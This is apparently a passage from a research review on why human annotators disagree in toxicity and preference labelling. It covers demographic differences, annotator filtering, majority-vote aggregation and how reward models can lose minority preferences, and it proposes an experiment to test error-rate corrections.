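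Interviews can show why annotators disagree. Survey researchers ask people to put a question into their own words or to think aloud while answering, which quickly exposes misread terms. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about why comments are toxic, did something similar by having annotators sort their disagreements by cause. Depending on the question, they had given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments. After they corrected errors and counted different answers as agreement when they accepted them as simultaneously correct, agreement was at least 72% on every question. In most of the remaining cases, annotators still disagreed but recognised the other answer as a valid reading. The original labels alone would not have distinguished these kinds of disagreement.

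Questions with known answers directly measure how often annotators slip or don't know the answer. A single annotator who misses 2 of 20 could have a true error rate from 1% to 32%, but 50 members of a group answering 20 questions each would be enough to estimate the group's average error rate to within about 2 percentage points. If that average is 10% and the group chooses B on 90% of the contested comparisons, the formula for flipped labels gives (0.90 − 0.10)/0.80, or 100% support for B. This again assumes that an error rate measured on facts also holds for matters of taste.

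### Why behaviour alone is not enough

All of these tests assume something about how people's choices relate to what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that such an assumption is unavoidable. They split a person into a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions, including every bias and mistake. They show that any behaviour is compatible with any reward, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever reward it receives.

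The flipped-label formula has a small version of this problem. A group that chooses B 90% of the time may prefer B and err on 10% of its answers, or prefer A and err on 90%. Both explanations predict the same labels and the same 18% rate of self-disagreement, so repeating the questions can't show which is right.

Most people would reject the second description as absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that they can't justify this by saying it is more complicated. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of the shortest program that describes them. Some of the simplest explanations are useless, such as that the person wants nothing and just behaves that way, or that they want exactly what they do and never err. A realistic account is longer because it has to specify hundreds of human biases.

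The theorem also applies to interviews, since what people say is behaviour too. When Ben says he misread the rules, we have to assume that he is sincere and understands his own thinking. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like these normative, because we can't get them from observation. They don't conclude that all interpretations are equally good. People routinely judge each other's mistakes and often agree, so they must share many such assumptions.

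Under two modest assumptions about preference data, repeated questions, questions with known answers, and interviews can separate most slips and misreadings from other answers. The assumptions are that people slip less than half the time, and that someone who changes an answer after a neutral clarification had misread the task. Assuming that the majority is right is much stronger, and the people it counts as mistaken have good reason to reject it.

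### Choices that no label can make

Even perfect knowledge of what everyone wants would not settle whether a task has a right answer. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, use the example of deciding whether a post is "dehumanizing". A platform can hold that its policy determines the answer, and that moderators disagree because the case is hard to judge. It can also hold that the policy is only guidance, and that a post which 60% of people find dehumanizing is somewhat dehumanizing. The labels are identical under both views, and Resnick and colleagues accept that a reasonable analyst could choose either.

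Telling whether an explanation corrects a misreading or changes someone's mind also takes judgement. Explaining which rules apply to Ben is clearly legitimate. Telling annotators over 60 how unpaid care affects a carer's health might change their answers about care homes too, and those answers would be better informed. But whoever picks the facts influences the result, and a developer could equally have told the younger annotators how people fare after moving into a home.

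Someone has to decide how much stable disagreement justifies separate rewards and, if there can be only one reward, how much weight each person's preferences get. Saravanan and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.15 in their simulations; it is not a result. Shirali and colleagues favour an average in which every user counts equally, but they call the choice a social and policy question and note that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

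## How far judgements follow demographic groups

The 80/20 example assumed that everyone in the minority prefers B on contested comparisons. But an error rate for people over 60 can erase an older person's preference only to the extent that other older people share it. Researchers have looked for shared preferences in judgements of toxic comments, chatbot safety and AI responses. Their findings seem to conflict, partly because some studies measure how far group averages differ, others whether people agree more with their own group than with outsiders, and others how much knowing someone's group helps predict their answer.

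### A real difference that predicts nothing

Suppose two groups are the same size, and 45% of one and 35% of the other call a comment toxic. With thousands of annotators, a 10-point difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Yet two members of the same group agree only slightly more often than two people from different groups, 52.5% of the time against 51.5%. For two equally large groups and a yes-or-no question, this gap is the square of the difference between the two groups' rates (0.10² = 0.01). Knowing someone's group doesn't help us predict their answer, because most people in both groups call the comment harmless. "Harmless" is the best guess for everyone, and it is right 60% of the time.

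| Share choosing B in each group | Difference in averages | Agreement within groups | Agreement across groups | Correct guesses, group unknown | Correct guesses, group known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% and 35% | 10 points | 52.5% | 51.5% | 60% | 60% |
| 60% and 10% | 50 points | 67% | 42% | 65% | 75% |
| 90% and 10% | 80 points | 82% | 18% | 50% | 90% |

Averages can also hide a difference. If one group chooses B on ten comparisons and A on ten others, and a second group does the reverse, both groups choose B half the time but never agree. The same can happen on a single item. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of a Reddit comment about abortion laws that four men and four women rated for offensiveness. The men and women gave the same average rating, but the men all chose points near the middle of the scale, while two women found the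 comment not offensive at all and one found it very offensive. With four people in each group, this difference could easily be chance.

*GRASP* (2023) presents a direct measure of agreement that combines the cohesion within a group with the cohesion between that group and everyone else. It then uses a permutation test to check whether the result could be chance, shuffling the group labels among the annotators many times and counting how often the shuffled groups look as distinctive as the real one. In two datasets, the method found systematic disagreements involving several intersectional subgroups, which are groups defined by more than one attribute, such as young women. With enough data, though, even a gap as small as the one-point agreement gap in the first row of the table would be statistically significant.

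### Toxic comments: beliefs count for more than race or gender

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate the same 15 social media posts and answer questionnaires about their beliefs. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five contained swear words. The table shows how strongly each characteristic was related to a person's average offensiveness rating for the anti-Black posts. The study reports a correlation (r) for beliefs and politics and a difference in standard deviations (d) for gender and race. The last column converts both to the share of variation in ratings that each characteristic accounts for. These shares overlap, so they can't be added up.

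| Characteristic | Published effect | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | r = −0.51 | 26% |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | r = 0.45 | 20% |
| Conservative politics | r = −0.37 | 14% |
| Gender (women rated higher) | d = 0.32 | about 2.5% |
| Race (Black annotators rated higher) | d = 0.30 | about 1% |

Black annotators gave these posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 and white annotators 3.59. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random Black annotator would give a higher average than a random white annotator only about 58% of the time. The correlation with racist beliefs is partly expected, because a questionnaire on resentment of minorities measures almost the same thing as the rating task. But it shows that a group defined by belief can have a far more distinctive view than one defined by race.

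Which group found a post more offensive also depended on its content. Conservative annotators rated anti-Black posts as less offensive than liberals did, and swearing as more offensive. In a second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, conservatives also rated posts in African American English as more offensive. If the majority's ratings were treated as correct, conservatives could therefore appear both to miss offensive posts and to flag inoffensive ones.

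On a broad mix of comments, such differences can cancel out. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) had 17,280 Americans each rate 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. They found no significant difference between conservatives and liberals. They report odds ratios, which compare people who differ in one characteristic but are otherwise alike. The table converts these to percentages by assuming that the comparison group flags 30% of comments.

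| Characteristic | Compared with | Odds ratio | Share flagged, if the comparison group flags 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Not important | 1.84 | 44% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 | 39% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 36% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.24 | 35% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Non-minority | 1.13 | 33% |
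| Conservative | Liberal | 1.02 (not significant) | 31% |
| Woman | Man | 0.95 (not significant) | 29% |

Religion has the largest effect here, but if the groups were equally large, even a 14-point gap would make people only about 2 points more likely to agree with someone from their own group than with someone from the other. Kumar and colleagues also oversampled comments that people tend to disagree about, so the gaps may be smaller on ordinary comments.

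The gaps between groups' judgements are probably larger when a comment is about the annotator's own group. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) cites a study by Goyal and colleagues in which LGBTQ+ annotators tended to find homophobic content more toxic than other annotators did. Averaging over thousands of random comments would mostly hide this difference.

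Demographic differences are more mixed for judgements of sexism. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) analysed English and Spanish tweets, each labelled as sexist or not by six people. Gender and age made no significant difference. Black annotators had 5.5 times the odds of white annotators of calling a tweet sexist, while annotators living in Africa had 0.06 times the odds of those in Europe. These two estimates are hard to interpret separately because some annotators are both Black and living in Africa. For them, the estimates combine to about 0.3 times the odds of a white annotator in Europe.

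The paper's headline result, that demographics account for 8% of the variation in labels, is a mistake. The statistical model attributes 33.72 units of variation to differences between tweets, 5.54 to differences between individual annotators and 0.30 to language. Logistic models of this kind also include a constant 3.29 units (π²/3) for the randomness of single choices. The 8% is that constant's share of the total (7.7%), not an estimate of demographic effects. Tweets account for 79% of the variation and individual annotators for 13%, even after adjusting for the annotators' demographics.

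### Chatbot safety

Comparing agreement within and across groups is easiest when many people judge the same items. Kumar and colleagues collected only five ratings per comment, too few to compare groups on a single comment. *DICES Dataset* (2023) introduced a set of conversations between people and chatbots, rated for safety by a diverse group of people, for studying differences between populations. The larger of its two parts has 990 conversations and 173 raters, balanced by gender and between the United States and India. *SimBench* (2025) reports an average of 72 responses per question for this part. If half of these come from each country, the margin of error for the difference between countries on a single question is about 23 percentage points. DICES can therefore reveal a large national difference on one conversation, but researchers need to average over many conversations to detect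 smaller differences.

In the smaller part, 123 raters judged all 350 conversations, and 104 remained after the dataset's creators filtered out low-quality raters. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, found that these raters disagreed widely but that demographics did little to predict their ratings. The researchers suggest that judging harm is too complex for demographics to capture. The raters scored 0.24 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was about the same for toxic comments (0.27), where demographics predicted ratings better, so low agreement does not by itself show that demographic groups disagree with each other.

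### Predicting one person's label

Inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average is called the ecological fallacy. White annotators may be more likely on average to label African American English as toxic, but we can't infer from this what a particular white annotator will do. Orlikowski and colleagues tested how much group membership improves predictions of a person's labels when the model has already trained on examples of them. They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 of the people in Kumar and colleagues' survey, about 22 labels per person. Their baseline was a language model with a separate output layer for each annotator. They then added a layer for each demographic group and, as a control, repeated this with annotators shuffled randomly between groups. The scores below are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives the toxic and harmless classes equal weight.

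| Annotators | No group layers | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.00 | 67.66 | 67.63 |
| Women | 62.23 | 62.25 | 62.41 |
| Non-binary people | 56.33 | 56.80 | 58.00 |

None of the differences were significant, and the same was true for age, education and sexuality. The shuffled groups are an important control because a larger model can improve just by having more parameters. However, this experiment provides little evidence about new annotators, for whom the developer has no labels and group membership might be more useful.

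Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested whether knowing annotators' demographics helps a model predict their individual ratings. They combined five datasets on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment, with 2,614 annotators in total. They trained Llama 3 8B, an open language model, to predict ratings from the text alone or from the text plus information about the annotator: demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both. When the test included annotators from the training data, demographics improved predictions, but the ID number improved them much more, and using both was no better than using the ID alone. When all the annotators in the test were new, demographics added almost nothing.

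The explanation is that a detailed profile can identify a single annotator. The intimacy data include only one Asian woman aged 35 to 39 with a graduate degree, so a model can use this profile to learn her personal habits. Demographics helped most for people with unique profiles and brought no consistent gain for people with profiles that many others shared. If the model had learned how groups judge, it should have done well on the common profiles, for which it had the most examples. The tests on new annotators included only 53 people for offensiveness and 25 for safety, so they could have missed a modest demographic effect.

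Two later models seem to contradict this. Xu and colleagues built DEM-MoE, which sends each text to specialised parts of a network depending on the annotator's demographics. It predicted toxicity ratings better than the models it was compared with for every demographic group, and did well on offensiveness and on conversations between doctors and patients, but not on DICES. However, the model also receives the annotator's identity, and from 40% (toxicity) to 92% (offensiveness) of the annotators in the test data were also in the training data. The gains could therefore come from a better way of learning about individuals.

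Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, argue that Orlikowski and colleagues found no benefit in 2023 because they used one attribute at a time and had too few labels to train a layer for each annotator. Their own model uses the full demographic profile, and on hate speech it scored an F1 of 0.725, compared with 0.415 for a model that saw only the text. But the size of the gain depends heavily on the encoder, the component that turns text into numbers:

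| Encoder | Hate speech, text only | Hate speech, with profile | Toxicity, text only | Toxicity, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 0.415 | 0.725 | 0.486 | 0.645 |
| BERT | 0.698 | 0.708 | 0.593 | 0.629 |
| RoBERTa | 0.702 | 0.710 | 0.613 | 0.645 |

Annotators marked about 43% of the hate speech test items as hateful, so a model that called everything hateful would score about 0.60. The text-only model with Sentence-BERT scored much lower than that, and most of the headline gain comes from comparing against it. With the other encoders, the gain on hate speech is about 0.01. The gain of 0.03 to 0.04 on toxicity is more convincing. But all but one of the 2,316 annotators in the hate speech data appeared in the training set, as did about two thirds of those in the toxicity test, so the models may again be using the profiles to identify individual annotators.

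Kumar and colleagues compared groups and individuals more directly by adjusting the score at which Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, flags a comment. Setting this threshold separately for each demographic group improved accuracy by 22%, and setting it for each individual improved it by 86%. Each person gave only 20 ratings, so some of the individual gain may come from fitting the threshold to rating mistakes.

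Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 open models on ratings of intimacy, offensiveness and politeness. Without a demographic profile, the models came closest to the judgements of white, college-educated annotators. Giving them a profile moved their answers towards the judgements of majority groups but away from those of minority groups, and the effect was strongest for offensiveness. Language models would therefore be least reliable at simulating annotators from minority groups, where developers most need simulated annotators because they have few human ones.

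### Preferences between AI responses

There is less evidence about how choices between AI responses differ between groups. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose among four responses to each. For most requests, the researchers hand-picked three model outputs, two to reflect opposite ends of a scale of values and one to be balanced. The fourth response was a language model's default answer. One scale ran from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression.

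In all five countries, most people's choices averaged near the balanced point, but many people leaned clearly towards each combination of values. A reward model for France or Brazil would therefore still average over people who want very different things. This fits the earlier finding that training on a country's own labels in PRISM improved the larger of two reward models by only 0.3 points.

That improvement may also be small because people can only express a preference between the responses they see. When Zhang and colleagues put the same requests to 21 language models in English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values, a range that matched only 41% of the American participants. If a user writes that they are struggling with a loss, a religious annotator might prefer a reply that mentions faith. But if all the replies are secular, the annotator's choice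 shows only which secular reply they liked better.

In sets of four responses from the same model, only 15% on average included one that reflected traditional values. If 90% of one group and 10% of another chose such a response when it was available, and the groups otherwise agreed, their 80-point difference would average only 12 points across the whole dataset. PRISM has this problem even though its responses came from 21 models. Zhang and colleagues found that standard training methods could not learn these differences in values from its responses. Asking a single model to write four responses that "represent diverse values" worked better, and raised the share of sets with a traditional response to 60%.

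They used this technique to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses, so we can compare agreement within and across groups on the same item. The dataset should reveal differences that don't show up in PRISM, but we can't use it to estimate how common they are in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the responses to bring them out.

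*Community Alignment* and PRISM concern what people want from a chatbot's answer. A study of what people think others should do found almost no difference between groups. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, had a language model write dilemmas, such as whether a manager should admit to being afraid of layoffs. Human annotators checked them, which left 2,262, and ten people then said which of two actions was better in each. In total, 550 people took part, mostly from the United States and the United Kingdom. The researchers calculated how often each group favoured the more empathetic, assertive, impulsive or emotionally controlled action:

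| Trait | England | United States | Women | Men | Aged 18 to 34 | Aged 55 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 49% | 49% | 49% | 49% | 51% | 48% |
| Emotion regulation | 50% | 46% | 47% | 48% | 48% | 51% |
| Empathy | 42% | 42% | 41% | 43% | 47% | 42% |
| Impulsiveness | 43% | 41% | 42% | 42% | 43% | 41% |

This is good evidence that, for instance, women don't generally favour more empathetic advice than men. But each figure is an average over hundreds of dilemmas, so groups could still disagree about particular ones. Younger people might recommend empathy towards a colleague and older people towards a parent, and the averages would still match. Ten answers per dilemma are too few to check this. The sample also leaves out most of the world, and Taubenfeld and colleagues recommend repeating the study in more countries.

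### What weak group differences mean for correction

Annotators' judgements differ most between groups when the content concerns people's beliefs or the annotator's own group, and when researchers group people by ideology, religion or experience of harassment. Gender differences are small nearly everywhere, and race matters less than one might expect, even for racist posts. Most disagreement is between people in the same demographic group.

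Which kind of correction is most dangerous depends on how far judgements follow demographic groups. The 80/20 example, again with one shared preference and errors measured against the majority's answer, can illustrate this if the people who prefer B are spread across age groups in different ways. Annotators over 60 make up a fifth of the total, and the correct support for B is 20%.

| Who prefers B | Error rates estimated for | Estimated rates | Support learned for B |
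|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of both age groups | Age groups | 13% for both | 17% |
| 60% of over-60s, 10% of others | Age groups | 20% and 12% | 15% |
| All over-60s, nobody else | Age groups | 26% and 10% | 7% |
| Any of the above | Individuals | 26% and 10% | 7% |

When a preference only loosely follows age, using error rates for age groups does limited harm. Using error rates for individuals does the full harm however loosely the preference follows age, because they pick out the people who prefer B in every age group. Individual rates were also more accurate in the crowdsourcing tests, so developers have good reason to use them, and withholding demographic data would not protect the minority. Rates based on repeated questions would avoid the problem.

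Rewards for demographic groups also satisfy fewer people than the 80/20 example suggested. Giving everyone A satisfies 80% of people. Giving each age group its own majority's favourite leaves this at 80% in the first row of the table and raises it to 84% in the second. Rewards for types learned from people's own choices could in principle satisfy everyone in all three cases.

Demographics remain useful for choosing annotators. Non-binary annotators supplied only 64 of the 10,359 labels in Zhang and Çöltekin's hate speech test, and because posts were assigned randomly, few of those labels would have been for posts attacking non-binary people. Zhang and Çöltekin recommend giving all annotators a shared set of items likely to be disputed. If that set includes posts about small groups, and enough members of those groups label it, a developer can find out whether those groups hold a distinct view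 before applying any correction.

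## What filtering, aggregation and reward training remove in practice

Many projects remove annotators whose labels seem unreliable without looking for distinct views. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested whether common filters remove spammers, who answer without doing the task properly, or people who merely disagree. They could use only two of the 22 datasets they considered, because the test needs labels from known spammers, and most of the other datasets had no record of who the spammers were or had lost the spammers' labels.

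One dataset was the smaller part of DICES, the chatbot safety ratings, whose creators had marked 19 of the 123 raters as spammers. The other was a survey of 207 crowd workers' opinions about crowd work, in which 40 of the workers were marked as spammers.

### Why the filters remove the wrong people

Fleisig and colleagues compared three filters. MACE estimates each annotator's competence, the probability that they give the true answer. It assumes that they otherwise pick a label out of habit, such as nearly always choosing "safe". CrowdTruth scores each annotator by multiplying their agreement with other annotators by their agreement with the combined label, and penalises disagreement less on ambiguous items. The third filter averages each annotator's Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, with the other annotators.

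Each filter ranks annotators, and the researchers removed those at the bottom. Removing a spammer corrects one mistake and removing a genuine annotator adds one, so a filter beats doing nothing only if more than half the people it removes are spammers. On the survey, no filter met this condition at any threshold. On DICES, MACE and kappa met it when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and did best at 2% to 4%, or about three to five people.

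The researchers also checked whether the remaining annotators' average ratings matched those of the genuine annotators. On the survey, the averages barely changed until the filters had removed about 5% of people, then moved away from the genuine annotators' averages. On DICES, CrowdTruth distorted the averages much faster than the other filters did. Fleisig and colleagues therefore recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators. Within this limit, even a filter that removed only spammers would leave at least 13 of the 19 spammers in DICES and 30 of the 40 in the survey.

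The filters fail partly because they rely on spammers answering at random. Most of the real spammers had answer patterns like everyone else's, and those who stood out were less random than genuine annotators because they kept giving the same answer. Suppose the two groups in the 80/20 example rate 100 conversations. Both consider 60 safe and 20 unsafe, and on the other 20 the majority says "safe" and the minority "unsafe". Genuine annotators in both groups mistakenly give the opposite of their intended answer 10% of the time.

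| Annotator | Matches the majority's answer |
|---|---|
| Genuine, from the majority | 90% |
| Spammer who always clicks "safe" | 80% |
| Genuine, from the minority | 74% |
| Spammer who clicks at random | 50% |

A filter that removes the annotators who agree least with the others will first remove the one who clicks at random, then the whole minority, before it removes the spammer who always clicks "safe".

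Fleisig and colleagues found a similar pattern with simulated spammers. All three filters were good at finding spammers who answered at random. When the spammers always gave the most common answer, CrowdTruth and kappa never did better than removing nobody. The kappa result is odd, because kappa subtracts chance agreement and should give a constant answer a score of zero. MACE found all of these spammers on DICES, because it can model an annotator who always gives the same answer. It failed on the survey, where most questions had the same most common answer, so the spammers' answers looked correct.

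The datasets' creators labeled people as spammers based partly on their answers, along with attention checks and other data, so they may have mislabeled some people with unusual views. The study also doesn't show which demographic groups the filters removed, or what a model trained on the remaining labels would learn.

It could not include MultiPref or HelpSteer2, the datasets used to test RGPO, because neither records which annotators are spammers. RGPO's low reliability scores on MultiPref are therefore hard to check. Huang and colleagues attribute the lowest scores mainly to annotators who had labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate, so some careful annotators may lose influence because they labelled few comparisons.

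### Judging annotators by their own consistency

In *ARTICLE*, Dutta, Zampieri and colleagues (2024) try to avoid penalising disagreement by checking whether each annotator's own labels are consistent. They give Mistral-7B, a small open language model, ten comments labelled by one annotator and have it predict that annotator's other labels. They remove the annotator if the predictions have an F1 score below 0.45. One removed annotator had marked one comment against government control of abortion as offensive and a similar one as inoffensive.

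At this threshold, ARTICLE kept about 70% of annotators in a sample from Kumar and colleagues' toxicity survey and 55% in VOICED, a set of YouTube comments. It kept over 80% of the comments in both. A language model predicted the combined labels of Democrats, Republicans and independents better after filtering with ARTICLE than with CrowdTruth. For Republicans in VOICED, it scored 0.605 with ARTICLE and 0.435 with CrowdTruth. But removing people who are hard to predict makes the remaining labels easier to predict, so the higher scores don't prove that the labels are better.

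ARTICLE may also classify people with unusual views as inconsistent. A language model can already predict roughly what people usually find offensive, so ten examples may be enough to predict a typical annotator's ratings but not those of someone who steadily applies an unusual standard. Occhipinti and colleagues found a lean towards white, college-educated annotators, which would make such errors more likely for other groups. The toxicity survey has 20 comments per person, leaving only ten for the test, so chance also affects the result. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that ARTICLE can't reliably separate justified disagreement from inconsistency.

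Checking for consistency also doesn't catch the spammers whom Fleisig and colleagues could identify. Someone who marks every comment offensive is easy to predict and would also pass a repeat test. When people compare pairs of responses, researchers can catch those who always click the same side by repeating a comparison with the order swapped.

### Whose judgements a majority vote keeps

Projects that keep all their annotators usually still combine the labels. Prabhakaran and colleagues measured how well majority votes represented individual annotators on eight tasks: hate speech, sentiment and six emotions. For joy, the majority vote represented most annotators about equally well. For disgust, 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label. About a third of the 1,481 sentiment annotators also had very low agreement with the majority.

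On the sentiment data, white annotators agreed with the majority at an average kappa of 0.42 and Black annotators at 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Differences by gender and politics were not significant. Moderates averaged 0.42, conservatives 0.40 and liberals 0.38. The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group. If the scores were normally distributed, a random white annotator would agree with the majority more than a random Black annotator about 55% of the time. The reported test implies 2,390 observations, but there were 1,481 annotators. If the researchers counted some people more than once, the result is less certain than it looks.

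Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, examined which labels disappear in two datasets about sexism. They compared the majority vote with its opposite, a rule that picks the label chosen by the fewest annotators. In one dataset, three people sorted each post into detailed categories, and the choice of rule made a large difference to the subtler ones:

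| Category | Fewest votes | Majority vote | Expert's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of harm | 2.5% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Dehumanisation and sexual objectification | 10.3% | 6.5% | 5.7% |
| Backhanded compliments | 3.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Condescending explanations or advice | 4.6% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Support for mistreating individual women | 5.4% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| All five | 26.1% | 10.9% | 12.0% |

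A majority vote removes less than the drop from 26% to 11% suggests, because the 26% in the first column comes from giving each post its least popular label. If annotators never split three ways, these categories made up roughly 16% of the individual labels. The difference is also smaller in the paper's test data, where condescending explanations account for 4.1% of posts under the fewest-votes rule and 3.3% under a majority vote.

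In the other dataset, five people judged whether each post was sexist, and they all agreed on 66% of posts. The fewest-votes rule raised the share of posts labelled sexist only from 31.5% to 34.3%, so majorities must have overruled people in both directions. On about 18% of posts, a minority saw sexism and the majority didn't, and on about 16% it was the other way round. A language model trained on the majority labels called 28% of posts sexist, and one trained on the fewest-votes labels called 49% sexist, so training amplified the small difference between the labels.

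To see how many outvoted labels were mistakes, an expert reviewed 100 disputed posts from each dataset and found the outvoted label valid in 69% and 76% of cases. A label counted as valid if someone could justify it, which is a low bar. In the dataset with detailed categories, most valid disagreements arose because a post fitted several categories and annotators could choose only one. Pandya and colleagues don't claim that the outvoted annotators belonged to minority groups. Their study is good evidence that majority votes discard defensible judgements, but it doesn't show that majority votes discard a group's preferences.

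Some preference datasets drop disputed items. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, removed 15% of its samples because annotators could not agree on the better response. These annotators were a small group of PhD students working from explicit criteria, so the same filter would probably remove more samples if the annotators were more varied and the choices more subjective.

### How well reward models match each group

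Even without filtering or noise, a pooled reward can serve groups unequally. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) compared pooled training with training that separates different patterns of preference, in a controlled setting without label noise. Separation raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and reduced the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points. A study of noise correction therefore needs an uncorrected pooled reward as its baseline.

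In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) audited nine existing reward models using PRISM. They turned participants' ratings into pairwise preferences and measured how often each reward model agreed with them. For each of nine attributes, they then calculated the gap in agreement rate between the best-matched and worst-matched groups.

| Attribute | Average gap, in points | Range across the nine models | People in the smallest group |
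|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 11.6 | 7.8–16.1 | 3 |
| English proficiency | 7.7 | 4.2–11.1 | 5 |
| Location | 5.9 | 2.7–8.1 | 43 |
| Ethnicity | 5.8 | 3.5–8.4 | 8 |
| Education | 4.4 | 2.5–6.0 | 3 |
| Age | 3.7 | 1.0–5.4 | 95 |
| Employment | 3.7 | 1.3–5.3 | 43 |
| Marital status | 3.6 | 2.0–7.3 | 21 |
| Gender | 2.5 | 0.8–5.6 | 20 |

The largest gaps are the least reliable, because a tiny group can easily end up at one extreme by chance. PRISM has only three Sikh participants, who supplied perhaps 140 pairs, so their agreement rate has a margin of error of at least 8 points. The result for location is more convincing because its smallest group has 43 people and the differences were significant for eight of the nine models. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), another audit, found that absolute alignment depends on the reward model, but the relative alignment of different groups is consistent.

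Neither result shows how much of any group's preferences the reward models lost. If a reward model matched the true preferences of two groups on 80% of pairs, and one group mislabeled 5% of pairs by mistake and the other 20%, the model would agree with 77% of the first group's labels and 68% of the second's. Labeling mistakes alone would produce a gap of 9 points, more than the average gap for every attribute except religion. PRISM participants also rated responses to their own prompts, so gaps could also arise because some groups asked questions with more obvious best answers.

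Li and colleagues propose a repair called FaRM. They had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group, then trained the reward model to give different groups' answers more equal scores:

loss = (1 − λ) × (difference between the two scores)² + λ × (distance from the original model)²

A larger λ keeps the reward model closer to the original. FaRM reduced the average gap across the nine attributes from 5.9 to 3.4 points in one small reward model and from 5.5 to 3.1 in another. The first model's average score on standard tests fell from 65.4 to 60.8, and the second's fell from 90.9 to 82.3.

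Smaller gaps don't mean that the reward preserves minority preferences. A reward model that gave every response the same score would have no gap but would be useless. If FaRM made the scores of A and B equal on a contested comparison, the reward would imply 50% support for B whether 20% or 80% of people preferred it. The training answers also come from a language model simulating members of groups such as Buddhists, rather than from real members.

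*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) instead constrains training so that the reward model ranks responses correctly at the same rate for every group. If a correct ranking is one that matches the annotator's label, no model can exceed 80% accuracy for a group whose annotators slip 20% of the time. Equal accuracy would then require the model to rank responses less accurately than it could for more careful groups.

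### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have estimated error rates for annotator groups in preference data, corrected for them and then evaluated the learned reward separately for each group. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* documents the loss of minority judgements about hate speech, but calls the extension of this finding to reward models "a hypothesis to be tested".

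*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar correction. It estimates each annotator's reliability while training a language model, using the same formula as the shared-preference method in the 80/20 example. With that method's results (7% support for B and a 26% error rate for the minority), RE-PO would give a minority annotator's label for B an 18% chance of being correct and train on it mostly as a vote for A. RE-PO improved win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by up to 7 points, but that benchmark doesn't show which annotators' preferences the model learned.

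Oh and colleagues come closest to measuring what is removed, because they report results by country. In all seven countries, their weights lowered accuracy on pairs that contradict the general reward model, by about a third on average, while accuracy on all pairs fell by only a point. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would hardly notice the loss. But some of the contradicting choices were probably mistakes, and without repeated labels nobody can tell how many.

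The missing experiment could build on Community Alignment, which has many judgements of the same responses. Zhang and colleagues told its 3,603 annotators to rely solely on their own opinions, which makes misreadings like Ben's less likely. Researchers would ask annotators to judge some comparisons again several days later, with the responses in the opposite order. If people contradict themselves 18% of the time, about 630 repeats per group would measure that rate to within 3 percentage points. At the 32% found in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the same precision would take about 930. Both figures assume independent answers, so the repeats should come from many people.

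The researchers would then train several reward models on the same labels. The last column shows the expected result in the 80/20 example, where the true support for B is 20%.

| Version | Basis for estimating errors | Learned support for B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 26% |
| One error rate for everybody | Majority's answer | 17% |
| Group error rates | Majority's answer | 7% |
| Group error rates, with annotators shuffled between groups | Majority's answer | 17% |
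| Individual error rates | Majority's answer | 7% |
| Group error rates | Repeated answers | 20% |
| Annotators weighted by self-consistency | Repeated answers | 26% |
| Separate rewards with group error rates | Repeated answers | 0% in the majority, 100% in the minority |

The shuffled version shows whether any effect comes from real groups. The self-consistency weighting that Ghafouri and colleagues propose changes nothing here, because both groups are equally consistent.

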